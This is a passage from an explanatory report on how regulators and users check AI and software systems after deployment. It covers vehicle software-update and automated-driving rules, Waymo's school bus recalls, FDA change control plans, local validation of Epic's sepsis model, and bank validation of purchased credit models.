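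This test is easier to apply than the AI Act's test for a substantial modification, because the carmaker can compare the update with specific entries in a file. But the carmaker still judges each update first, and if it wrongly decides that one is harmless, the authority may not find out until it inspects the records.

Next, the carmaker enters the new versions and their hashes in the register, lists the cars that should receive the update, and confirms that it suits their hardware. Cars with an older steering motor might have to be left out. The carmaker must protect the update from manipulation during delivery, and each car needs safeguards against installing an invalid one.

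For an update sent over the air, the car must have enough power to finish the installation. The carmaker must tell the owner what the update is for and prevent driving during the installation if that would be unsafe. If the installation fails, the car must return to the previous version or enter a safe state. Afterwards, an inspector can read the RXSWIN through the car's diagnostic port.

If the update had only corrected the wording of a warning message, the RXSWIN could have stayed the same. UL advises carmakers to use a unique number for each software version, but the Regulation requires a new one only when a change leads to an extended or new approval. Two cars with the same RXSWIN can therefore run slightly different software, and only the register distinguishes them.

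### How much does the number prove?

The RXSWIN is a label, so altered software could still report the approved number. The Regulation therefore requires carmakers to protect it against unauthorised changes and to explain their method to the authority in confidence. But the measures need only "reasonably" prevent tampering, and the Regulation does not prescribe attestation. A matching number at an inspection is good evidence against an honest mistake, such as a workshop installing the wrong version, but weaker evidence against deliberate modification.

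The numbers are also becoming more common. According to an interpretation paper summarised in *UN R156*, from the vehicle-rule tracking site GlobalAutoRegs, the Regulation's 01 series of amendments requires a number for every approval the carmaker assesses when it updates registered vehicles, unless the carmaker plans no software updates for the system.

### Detecting and reporting attacks

A companion rule, UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), covers cybersecurity. It also requires a management system with a three-year certificate, and the system must apply from development until the last vehicle of the type is off the road.

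The carmaker must continually monitor for attacks and new vulnerabilities, including by analysing data and logs from cars on the road, while respecting drivers' privacy. When a threat needs a response, the carmaker must deal with it "within a reasonable timeframe", which the Regulation does not define. It must also keep data that allow investigators to reconstruct an attack. At least once a year, it must report the results to the authority and confirm that its defences still work. If the report or the response is inadequate, the authority can withdraw the certificate, and the vehicle may then lose its approval.

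Unlike the maker of the promotion tool, a carmaker can't rely only on its own tests. The authority, or a technical service working for it, must also test a vehicle to verify that it has the documented security measures. These tests are done by sampling, with a focus on the highest risks. The authority must refuse approval if the carmaker's own tests were insufficient.

### The UN rules on automated driving

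Regulations 155 and 156 cover cyberattacks and software updates, but an unaltered car running approved software can still drive badly. This gap matters most for automated driving systems, which do all the driving while they are on.

On 24 June 2026, the UN forum established a global technical regulation on these systems, GTR No. 26. The United States, China, the EU and the UK were among those that voted for it, according to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). It does not bind carmakers directly, because each country decides whether to put it into national law. The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) considers it almost certain that the United States won't do so. American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and federal standards have to be more specific than this text.

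A parallel text, UN Regulation No. 185, is for countries that use type approval. Countries have six months from the formal notification of 30 July to object (United Nations, 2026), and unless more than one-fifth of them do, the regulation will enter into force around 30 January 2027. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) instead reported that the new rules would enter into force in about a month.

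Under both texts, the main evidence is a safety case, a structured argument that the system poses no unreasonable risk. For example, a company might claim that its cars stop for school buses and support this with simulations, track tests and trips on real roads. It would have to show that the simulator is credible, and describe the roads, weather and traffic the system is designed for.

The company also needs an audited safety management system covering the product's whole life. After release, it must monitor its cars, investigate and report safety-relevant events, and use what it learns to update its hazard analysis. Each car must store safety data and protect it from manipulation.

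Sidley notes that the draft set no quantitative performance requirements. For instance, it required that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision". According to UN News, the general standard is performance at least as good as a competent human driver's. As with Article 15 of the AI Act, much therefore depends on who judges the evidence. An authority with few specialists could have trouble challenging a long and well-written safety case.

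The forum is still working on how to apply the rules. Its guidance document is due for possible adoption in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs also summarises papers from October 2026 that raise unsettled issues. The UK found requirements in Regulation 185 that had no matching assessment. Japan wants to discuss systems in which a single AI model does everything from perception to decisions, because investigators may be unable to find the cause of an accident. The Netherlands proposed auditing how companies manage their AI, partly to avoid re-approving every model update. That would save a lot of work, but the authority would have to trust the company's process for changes that could alter how the car drives.

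The European Commission presented research on warning signs of crashes. In a dataset of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, the distance to the vehicle ahead distinguished crashes from normal driving with an AUC of 0.883. Tracking such measures could make monitoring more useful, because regulators might not have to wait for collisions.

### Who answers for a car without a driver?

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 divides responsibility between two roles. Each authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", usually the manufacturer or software developer, which is responsible for how the vehicle drives. If the vehicle makes journeys without a person ready to take over, a licensed "no-user-in-charge operator" must oversee them and is responsible for detecting and dealing with problems such as a breakdown or a blocked road.

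This resembles the AI Act's division between provider and deployer, but a deployer under the AI Act needs no licence. Under the UK law, either company can commit an offence by withholding safety information from the authorities or giving false safety information. One company may hold both roles. In June 2025, the UK government said it expected to implement the UK law fully in the second half of 2027.

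### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo builds its own driving system and operates driverless taxis in several American cities. In December 2025 it recalled the software because some of its taxis had passed stopped school buses. American drivers generally must stay stopped while a school bus has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out.

Most of what follows comes from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the document Waymo filed with the US road safety regulator.

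| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | Date of the software release with the fault; most cars receive it in mid-September |
| 22 September | First known incident: a car slows to 5 mph for a school bus, then proceeds too early |
| 25 September to 14 November | Period covered by 12 traffic citations related to the fault |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation |
| 30 October | Waymo decides to send out a fix outside its usual release schedule |
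| 5 to 17 November | Waymo updates all 3,067 affected systems |
| 2 December | Waymo's Safety Board decides on a recall |
| 10 December | Waymo files the recall report |

The cars had long included a feature that moved them out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. The August release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. As a result, the software sometimes classified a car waiting behind or opposite a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on. No collisions resulted.

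Waymo knew which software every car was running, so it could define the affected group exactly. It also owned all the cars, so it could update them without contacting other owners. But checking software identity, whether through an RXSWIN or an attestation, would not have revealed the fault, because the cars were running the release Waymo intended.

### What the fleet revealed

Waymo learned from its fleet on the road that a change to one component had made an older component behave dangerously. The recall report does not describe Waymo's tests before the August release, but whatever tests it ran did not prevent the problem. Its engineers found the cause in October while analysing why its cars were passing school buses more often.

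Ordinary test driving would probably have taken a long time to expose the problem. If all 3,067 cars had run the faulty software throughout the 51 days in which the 12 citations occurred, the rate would have been about one citation per 13,000 car-days (3,067 × 51 / 12). A test fleet of 50 cars would have needed about 260 days, on average, to produce one citation. Police miss many violations, so incidents were more common than citations. Even with ten incidents for every citation, the test fleet would have needed about 26 days, on average, to produce an incident.

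A simulation could have revealed the fault much faster if it had included a car waiting at a school bus long enough to decide that it is in the way. Waymo can now add that situation to its tests, but someone still has to think of other situations that might cause faults.

The Austin school district in Texas also contributed evidence, documenting 19 incidents, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. Five came after Waymo's letter of 5 November assuring the district about its software updates. Waymo didn't finish installing the fix until 17 November, so some of the five may have involved cars without it. The delay can't explain another incident on 1 December, which CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school bus passings in Texas* describes. The district asked Waymo to stop operating near schools at pick-up and drop-off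 times, and Waymo refused.

The repair was quick because Waymo both built and operated the cars, so it had the code and the driving records. It began installing the fix 44 days after the first known incident. But Waymo also judged whether the fix had worked, and the school district had independent grounds for doubting that it had.

An incident on 12 January 2026 had a different cause. According to preliminary findings from the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus. It then sent a remote assistant in Michigan a query about whether the vehicle was a school bus with active signals. The assistant replied "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms.

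Testing only the driving software would not have covered that mistake. If the UK Act had applied, the self-driving entity would have been responsible for the August fault, and the operator would probably have been responsible for the assistant's answer. Waymo would have been responsible for both, but a regulator could have examined its remote staff under the operating licence without reopening the software's approval.

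Five ordinary vehicles passed the same bus, so the Waymo car would have looked acceptable compared with the average driver on that street. The UN standard of a competent human driver is stricter, because a competent driver would have stayed where the car had stopped. In Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), the company's chief safety officer cites a rate of injury crashes involving pedestrians 12 times lower than human drivers'. That figure can be right even if the cars handle school buses badly, because a fault this specific hardly affects the average.

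Waymo has since recalled its software for other faults. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), filed in May, concerns cars that might slow down but not stop for flooded lanes on faster roads. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed in July, covers cars that could enter motorway construction zones at speed. One possible cause was that the software gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. In the school bus fault, the software similarly put getting out of the way above staying still. Each priority is sensible by itself, so testing them separately can easily miss the conflict.

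## Medical AI in the United States: planned changes and local performance

Unlike Waymo, the maker of a medical AI system usually sells it to hospitals, whose patients, equipment and record-keeping may differ from those in the maker's tests. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medical devices before sale and can approve future changes to an AI model in advance. Each hospital is largely left to find out for itself whether the model works there.

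### Approving a change before anyone makes it

A manufacturer generally has to apply to FDA again if a change could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. This is a heavy burden for a company that wants to retrain its model every year. Under a predetermined change control plan, FDA reviews planned changes together with the original device. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application if it follows the plan. The EU AI Act has a similar exemption for planned changes.

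The current guidance, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that a plan have three parts. FDA's December 2024 edition explains them in detail:

- The description of modifications lists each planned change and the performance it should achieve. It also specifies how often updates will happen, whether they install automatically, and whether every hospital gets the same version.
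- The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it. It fixes the acceptance criteria in advance and keeps the test data away from the developers.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, including the risk of bias, and considers how the changes affect one another and what they add up to.

An authorised plan can cover retraining on new data of the same kind or support for another make of scanner, but not a new intended use. The guidance is not binding, but a manufacturer that departs from its authorised plan will generally be selling the device illegally, and FDA can seek a seizure or an injunction.

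### One retraining that passes and one that fails

One of FDA's hypothetical examples is intensive care software that reads signals such as blood pressure and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer wants to retrain the model to reduce false alarms without losing much sensitivity (the share of unstable patients it detects). FDA leaves the numbers blank, so the figures here are invented.

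The plan allows a release if false alarms fall significantly and sensitivity is no more than three percentage points below the original model's. To allow for chance, the whole 95% confidence interval for the difference must lie above −3 points. The manufacturer tests the old and new models on the same 1,000 unstable patients, whose records the developers have never seen. If b patients trigger an alarm only from the old model and c only from the new one, the difference in sensitivity is (c − b)/n, and its standard error is

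**√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n**

Here n is 1,000. Suppose the manufacturer retrains the model twice, a year apart, and false alarms fall enough both times.

| Comparison | Detected only by the older model | Detected only by the newer model | Change in sensitivity (points) | 95% interval | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First retraining against the original | 25 | 20 | −0.5 | −1.8 to +0.8 | Yes |
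| Second retraining against the original | 40 | 25 | −1.5 | −3.1 to +0.1 | No |
| Second retraining against the first | 30 | 20 | −1.0 | −2.4 to +0.4 | Yes |

The manufacturer can release the first retrained model. It documents the change, updates the labelling and informs hospitals. The second model fails because the test can't rule out a loss of more than three points, even though the measured loss is only half the limit. Under the protocol, the manufacturer must record the failure and may not release the update. It may repeat the test only if it finds that the cause of the failure was unrelated to the plan. This restriction makes it harder to keep testing until a model passes by luck.

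The second model would have passed if the manufacturer had compared it only with the first retrained version. FDA recommends comparing each new version with both the original and the latest one.

The manufacturer can't go beyond the plan after a good result either. If the retrained model could also predict instability before it began, the manufacturer would need to submit a new application to advertise this. It would probably also need one if it had to change how it decides which test patients were really unstable.

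FDA also wants hospitals to know which version of a device they have. It recommends that the labelling describe the changes made so far. A device that must carry a unique identifier needs a new one when it becomes a new version or model, though the identifier, like a vehicle's RXSWIN, only labels the version.

### Measuring performance in real use

A change plan covers the manufacturer's changes to the model, but the model can also get worse through drift. In 2025 FDA asked for comments by 1 December on measuring the performance of AI-enabled devices in real use. In Compliance Magazine's *FDA Looks for Real-World Performance Data on AI-Enabled Medical Devices* lists performance metrics, sources of data, and what should trigger a response among the topics. Yoo and Bailey, in *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance*, note that an earlier draft guidance outlined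 expectations for monitoring over a device's whole life. It is unclear whether FDA has finalised that draft.

On 18 August 2026, FDA issued a discussion paper on evaluating devices that use generative AI before sale and monitoring them afterward (FDA, 2026). The paper sorts devices by how independently they act and how serious a wrong output would be, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). The Chamber, a business federation, supports the approach but wants FDA to refine it. RAPS's *GenAI* reports that FDA has received more than 500 comments.

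The most practical step became public in early December. *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* (Yesil, 2026) reports that FDA awarded ECRI, a patient safety organisation, a contract for a system to track AI devices after release. More than 1,600 authorised AI devices are available, and regulators have had no central way to follow their performance. The contract could change that, but neither it nor the discussion paper requires manufacturers or hospitals to measure anything.

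### What recalls reveal

Until such a system exists, recalls are one of the few public signs that a device has failed in use. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI-enabled devices with FDA's recall records in November 2024. Sixty of the devices (6.3%) had been recalled, 182 times in total, and 109 of those recalls involved errors in diagnosis or measurement. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for all devices cleared by the same route.

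That route, known as 510(k), requires the manufacturer to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. It does not require a prospective study, which follows patients forward in time. Lee and colleagues found that devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjusting for company type, clearance period and medical specialty. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls.

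A later analysis makes the link between validation and recalls look less certain. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, studied 903 devices, of which manufacturers had recalled 43. The recall rate was 7.8% for devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6% for devices with one, but the gap shrank after the analysis accounted for other features. For a typical device with no reported safety problems, the estimated risk of recall within a year was 4.9% without a study and 3.7% with one, and the ranges of uncertainty overlapped widely. Recalls were more strongly associated with problems in how people used the device, which tests on stored data would be unlikely to reveal.

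Recalls are also an imperfect measure of failure because someone has to notice the fault first, so a faulty device that nobody monitors may never be recalled. Few devices have better evidence. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, could link only 34 of those devices to registered prospective trials. Three of the 1,357 had been evaluated on outcomes such as deaths or readmissions.

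### The Epic sepsis model

These recall figures don't include the best-known failure of a hospital AI tool, which involved a sepsis model from Epic Systems. Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection in which organs start to fail, and early treatment saves lives. Epic, which supplies software to more than half of US hospitals and health systems, released the model in 2018 to score patients' risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals installed it.

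In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published an independent test using past records from their own hospital. It covered 27,697 adults and 38,455 hospitalisations between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of those hospitalisations (7%).

| Measure | Result in Michigan |
|---|---|
| AUC (0.5 is no better than chance) | 0.63, against 0.76 to 0.83 reported by Epic |
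| Sepsis cases the model flagged | 843 of 2,552 (33%) |
| Hospitalisations with an alert | 6,971 of 38,455 (18%) |
| Hospitalisations with an alert in which the patient had sepsis | 12% |
| Sepsis cases the model flagged when the patient had not received timely antibiotics | 183 of 2,552 (7%) |

Staff would have had to examine about eight patients to find one case, even if they responded only to each patient's first alert. The 183 cases in the last row matter most, because in those the alert could have given doctors information they had not already acted on.

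The gap in AUC arose largely because Epic and the Michigan researchers defined sepsis and its onset differently. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains in University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated the onset from the doctor's intervention, such as an order for antibiotics. A model can do well in that test by recognising that a doctor already suspects sepsis. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the one federal health agencies use and removed scores that came after a doctor had intervened. Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed the findings. Singh did not think Epic's analysis was wrong, but he considered its definition imprecise and of little clinical use.

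Other hospitals got very different results. The AUC in external tests ranged from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. University of Michigan IHPI's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. So a single test in Michigan couldn't show how well the model worked elsewhere.

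Hospitals installed the model without FDA clearance. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes some software that supports clinical decisions from the definition of a medical device. One condition is that clinicians can review the basis for the software's recommendations themselves. FDA's 2022 guidance on decision support treated sepsis alert software as a device. FDA revised that guidance in January 2026, and it is unclear how the revision affects sepsis alerts already in use.

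### A better model that still varies between hospitals

In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model that each hospital can fine-tune on its own past records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems, all of which had fine-tuned it. To compare the health systems, the researchers set the alert threshold at each so that the model caught 60% of the sepsis cases in the analysis.

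| Health system | AUC | Threshold score for catching 60% of cases | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Sepsis cases left out of the analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15% |
| Emory (Atlanta) | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 10% |
| MetroHealth (Cleveland) | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20% |

The second version outperformed the first at every site, where the first had AUCs of 0.65 to 0.84. It was also better at identifying sepsis before doctors acted. But the alerts remain a burden, because staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 of them to catch one case that will develop within 12 hours.

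Epic advises against relying on scores from a patient's first hour if there is no blood count yet, so Wong and colleagues left out patients who developed sepsis in that time. If those patients count as missed, the model caught about 42% of Michigan's cases (60% of the remaining 70%). The same software could therefore be less useful at a hospital with a slow laboratory.

The thresholds also don't transfer between hospitals. Michigan used a threshold of 14 and would have missed more cases with Emory's threshold of 37. Fine-tuning gives each hospital its own model, so tests done elsewhere, by Epic or another hospital, don't cover that exact model. Wong and colleagues recommend that every health system validate the model locally.

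By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, but more than 100 organisations still used the first.

### What hospitals have to do

FDA's device rules mostly bind manufacturers. A 2024 federal rule implementing Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which bars discrimination in health care, places separate duties on hospitals and other providers that receive federal funds. They must make reasonable efforts to identify patient care decision support tools that use inputs measuring race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one. These duties have applied since May 2025. A federal court struck down the rule's provisions on gender identity in October 2025, but the decision did not concern these tools. It is unclear whether the government has since changed this part of the rule or how actively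 it enforces it.

*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* reports that the second Epic model uses patients' age, so a hospital that uses the model appears to have this duty. The hospital could compare the model's performance across groups, as Wong and colleagues did for age, sex, race and ethnicity. They found no major differences beyond those associated with how common sepsis was in each group. But the rule covers discrimination, not accuracy in general, so a tool that missed two-thirds of sepsis cases in every group might satisfy it.

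Voluntary guidance goes further. In September 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, whose members include health systems and technology companies, published recommendations on using AI responsibly. They cover governance, privacy and transparency, data security, quality monitoring, confidential reporting of safety problems, assessment of risk and bias, and staff training. Quality monitoring could reveal a failing sepsis model, but a hospital can choose not to do it. Bank regulation, by contrast, gives the user of a model a central role in validating it.

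RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* reports that Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, wants Congress to create a separate framework for models that academic medical centres develop and use. He thinks regulators should neither treat these models as commercial devices nor leave them unregulated. His proposal would not help a small hospital that buys all its models from a vendor.

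### Should every hospital validate its models?

The four health systems used the same product but needed very different thresholds, which makes a strong case for local validation. Only the hospital knows how quickly its laboratory returns blood counts or how many alerts its nurses can handle.

But a proper validation needs people who can extract the data, define sepsis consistently and analyse the results. A small hospital may have no such staff, and even with funding it would have too few cases. Suppose it has 2,000 patients a year, 3% of whom develop sepsis. If the model catches 36 of those 60 cases, its measured sensitivity is 60%, with a 95% interval of about 48% to 72%. Narrowing the interval to five percentage points either side would take about 370 cases, or six years of records, and Epic may release another version of the model in that time.

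A small sample can still reveal a serious failure. If the model caught only 20 of the 60 cases, as the first version's record in Michigan would suggest, the interval would run from about 21% to 45%, and the hospital could be fairly confident that the model was catching less than the expected 60%. The hospital can measure the alert burden even sooner, since counting alerts doesn't require deciding who had sepsis.

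A sensible minimum would therefore be for every hospital to count the alerts, review the records of missed cases, and check whether the threshold suits its patients. Small hospitals could leave the fuller analysis to a network or university. Wong and colleagues ran the same analysis separately at each site and pooled only the results, so no patient data had to leave a hospital. Pooling has limits, though, because a good average can hide a hospital where the model works badly, and locally tuned versions are not quite the same product. Vendors could reduce the cost by building the basic checks into their software, but the hospital would still need to review some cases itself because Epic's own definition of sepsis was part of the original problem.

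Hospitals should ideally run these checks before they switch on the alerts. Active alerts may prompt doctors to order the cultures and antibiotics that researchers use to identify sepsis, which can make the model look more accurate than it is. Wong and colleagues couldn't run both versions silently because the hospitals already depended on the alerts, although sepsis rates did not change noticeably after the hospitals changed versions. A hospital also needs to repeat the checks after each update. If the device has an FDA change plan, the manufacturer should announce its updates. For a tool that FDA has not reviewed, the hospital should require advance notice in its contract.

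## Bank models: the user must validate what it buys

American bank supervisors have long expected a bank to test any model it buys, even if the vendor won't reveal how the model works. For 15 years that expectation came mainly from *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), often called SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, issued it with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks.

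The guidance covers many kinds of models, including those that help decide who gets a loan. It defines model risk as the potential for harm from decisions based on wrong or misused model outputs. For example, a scorecard for car loans can work as its developers intended and still cause harm if a bank uses it for mortgages.

In April 2026 the agencies replaced this text with a shorter and looser one. The old text has more detail on how to validate a model, and a bank may continue to follow it.

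### Three parts of validation

The 2011 text divides validation into conceptual soundness, ongoing monitoring and outcomes analysis.

To evaluate conceptual soundness, validators examine the model's design and the evidence behind it. They check whether the method suits the purpose and whether the development data resemble the bank's own customers. They also test robustness, including the model's sensitivity to small changes in its inputs. They should sometimes change several inputs at once, because a model may handle a small error in income or in debt but not both together. Stress tests use extreme values to find where the model stops being reliable.

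Through ongoing monitoring, the bank checks that the model still works as products, customers and markets change. This includes "process verification", in which the bank confirms that its data are still accurate, that only approved people can alter the model's code, and that every change is logged. These checks come close to runtime integrity. The bank should also track how often loan officers overrule the model. If they overrule it often, or if their decisions turn out better than the model's, the model probably needs revising.

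Outcomes analysis compares a model's predictions with what happened. Its best-known form is back-testing, which uses data from a period that the developers did not use to build the model. Suppose a model predicts that 4% of borrowers in one score band will default within a year, and the bank has lent to 1,000 of them. If the prediction is right and defaults are independent, the observed rate should fall between about 2.8% and 5.2% in 95% of such tests, so a rate of 5.5% calls for an investigation. The real range is wider because defaults are not fully independent. One factory closure, for example, can cause many borrowers to default.

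### Who may challenge the model?

The 2011 text relies on "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by informed people who can get the model changed. They need an incentive to find faults, the competence to recognise them and enough influence to make managers act. Validators should generally have no part in building or using the model, and no stake in the result.

This is stricter than the AI Act's self-assessment, which lets the person who designed a weak test approve it. But the validators still work for the bank. The Federal Reserve and OCC suggest tying validators' pay to the quality of their reviews, and want internal auditors to check whether validators really challenge the models.

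The agencies did not trust the model's users to challenge it enough, because users are less likely to question a result that benefits them. For example, a lending manager whose bonus depends on the number of loans has little reason to complain that the model approves too many people.

### What changed in April 2026

On 17 April 2026 the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation issued joint guidance. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) supersedes SR 11-7. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also withdraws several related documents, including 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models.

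| | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Banks covered | All, in proportion to their size and use of models | Mainly those with over $30 billion in assets |
| Review of each model | At least once a year | Depends on the model and its use |
| Validators | Generally no role in development or use | Enough independence to stay objective |
| Sensitivity analysis and stress tests | Yes | Not mentioned |
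| Control over changes to code | Approved people only, with a log | Not mentioned |
| Purchased models | Vendor supplies test results; bank validates its own use and plans for losing the model | Bank or an outside party validates; no plan for losing the model mentioned |
| Generative AI and agents | Not mentioned | Outside the scope |

The agencies attribute the revision to supervisory experience, industry feedback and advances in modelling. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell calls the result more flexible, with "streamlined" expectations for purchased models.

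The Federal Reserve's 2026 *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* keeps the central principle that validating vendor products is an important part of managing model risk, even when the vendor withholds its code, data or method. A bank that ignores the guidance will no longer face supervisory criticism for that alone, but examiners can still act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or an unsafe or unsound practice.

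A bank can therefore skip validation without consequence until something goes wrong, which weakens the incentive to find faults early. The $30 billion threshold also leaves out many banks that are too small to build their own models and so probably depend most on vendors. The agencies make an exception for smaller banks with significant exposure to model risk. One argument for the threshold is that a bank with two statisticians can't do the work of a department of 200, but it could still do some of the simpler checks.

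### Buying a credit model

Suppose a bank with $50 billion in assets buys a model that scores applicants for personal loans. The model uses machine learning but is neither generative nor agentic, so the 2026 guidance applies.

The bank first asks the vendor for its test results, the model's limitations, and a description of the data used to develop it, but it may not get everything. RiskSpan, a consultancy that does this work, lists common obstacles in *Validating Vendor Models*: validators often can't interview the developer or read the code, the documentation is inadequate, and the development data are missing. If the vendor reports excellent results for two million borrowers nationwide, but the bank lends mostly to farm workers with seasonal incomes, the bank needs to know how many of the two million were like its own borrowers.

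The bank then runs the model on its own past loans and compares the scores with who repaid. This test covers only people the bank accepted, because it has no repayment records for the rest. If its old process refused most applicants under 25, the records contain little evidence about how well the new model scores them. A credit bureau's records may show how some of those people repaid other lenders. Even without the model's code, the bank can run sensitivity tests, for example by submitting the same application with income 2% higher and lower.

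The bank should use the validation results to set limits on the model's use. For example, it might let the model decide only on loans up to $25,000 for people with at least two years of credit history, and send all other applications to a loan officer. It should track how many applications fall near those limits and document any vendor settings it changes.

The bank also needs a benchmark, such as its previous scorecard or a credit bureau's score. If the new model and the benchmark disagree about 600 of 10,000 applicants, validators can examine those applications and later compare how the accepted borrowers repaid. Disagreement doesn't prove that the new model is wrong, since the benchmark is only another prediction. Agreement is weaker evidence if both models use the same credit bureau file, because an error in the file would affect both.

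Finally, the bank needs a fallback in case the vendor fails, ends the contract or withdraws the model. The bank could use its old scorecard, but only if it maintains the scorecard's data feeds and continues to test it. Otherwise the bank might discover during an emergency that its systems no longer record a field the scorecard requires.

### A drift check, worked through

Once the model is in use, the bank can check whether the mix of scores has changed. A common measure in credit scoring is the population stability index (PSI), which sums one term for each score band:

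**PSI = Σ (a − e) ln(a/e)**

Here e is the expected share of applicants in the band (usually taken from the development data), a is the share of recent applicants in the band, and ln is the natural logarithm.

| Score band | Expected share | Observed share | a − e | ln(a/e) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 25% | 15% | −0.10 | −0.511 | 0.051 |
| Middle | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| High | 25% | 35% | 0.10 | 0.336 | 0.034 |
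| Total | 100% | 100% | | | 0.085 |

No contribution can be negative, because a − e and the logarithm always have the same sign. So a fall in one band can't cancel a rise in another.

Analysts usually treat a value below 0.1 as little change, 0.1 to 0.25 as a moderate change worth investigating, and anything above 0.25 as a major change that may require a new model. Some use 0.2 instead of 0.25. These are rules of thumb, and neither version of the US guidance contains them. The example counts as "little change", although the share of applicants in the high band has grown by two-fifths.

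The cut-offs also ignore the number of applicants. If the development sample is very large and nothing has really changed, chance alone produces an average index of about

**(number of bands − 1) / number of recent applicants**

With ten bands and 100 applicants, a small lender would get 0.09 on average by chance alone, and would exceed 0.1 about a third of the time. With three bands and 1,000 applicants, chance would produce a value above 0.006 only about 5% of the time, so 0.085 would almost certainly reflect a real change.

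The index also depends on the choice of bands. If the bank in the example merged its low and middle bands, the index for the same applicants would be only 0.048. The bank should fix the bands before it sees the new data.

### Why a low index does not prove accuracy

The index uses scores and no repayment records. Suppose that within a year 12% of borrowers in the low band default, 4% in the middle band and 1% in the high band. If the bank lends to 10,000 people in the expected proportions, it should see 525 defaults. Now suppose a recession doubles the default rate in every band before it affects anyone's credit file. The scores stay the same and the index is zero, but 1,050 borrowers default.

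An index of 0.085 can also have different causes. If the bank has attracted better customers, the observed proportions should produce about 415 defaults. If a credit bureau has instead stopped reporting some missed payments, the same kinds of people as before now get higher scores. About 525 will then default, and the bank will have set aside too little for losses.

Calculating the index separately for each input could help locate the second problem, because the number of reported missed payments would suddenly fall. But to find out whether the model is still accurate, the bank has to compare predictions with repayments, which takes at least a year for a prediction about the next 12 months. The 2011 guidance recommends early-warning measures in the meantime, but not as a substitute for the full back-test. These measures could include the share of borrowers who miss their first payment.

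### Validating a hosted language model

These methods are harder to apply if the bank uses a large language model on another company's servers, for example to read applicants' bank statements and estimate who will default.

The 2026 guidance excludes generative AI and agents because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The bank's own risk management is supposed to determine the controls for them. The exclusion is odd because the guidance covers a conventional scorecard, which the bank's statisticians could check in a few weeks, but not a language model, which they may be unable to check fully.

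Conceptual soundness is the hardest part to assess, because the bank usually has little information about the training data and can't inspect the weights. The 2026 text says that benchmarking against other models may sometimes be more practical than examining the theory behind a model. Benchmarking helps, but two language models trained on much of the same internet text could make the same mistakes.

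Back-testing requires data from a period that the developers did not use, and the bank may not know which periods the training data cover. If the bank tests the model on loans made to small firms in 2023, the training data may include news reports of which firms later collapsed. The model would then appear to predict failures that it had partly memorised. Removing the firms' names would reduce the problem, though a distinctive business might still be recognisable.

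The bank could avoid this by testing only on new loans, but then it has to wait for the outcomes. If defaults take a year to observe and the host replaces each version after nine months, the bank will never complete a back-test of the version it is using. Comparing a hosted model's answers over time can reveal that the host has replaced it, but not whether the new version judges credit any better.

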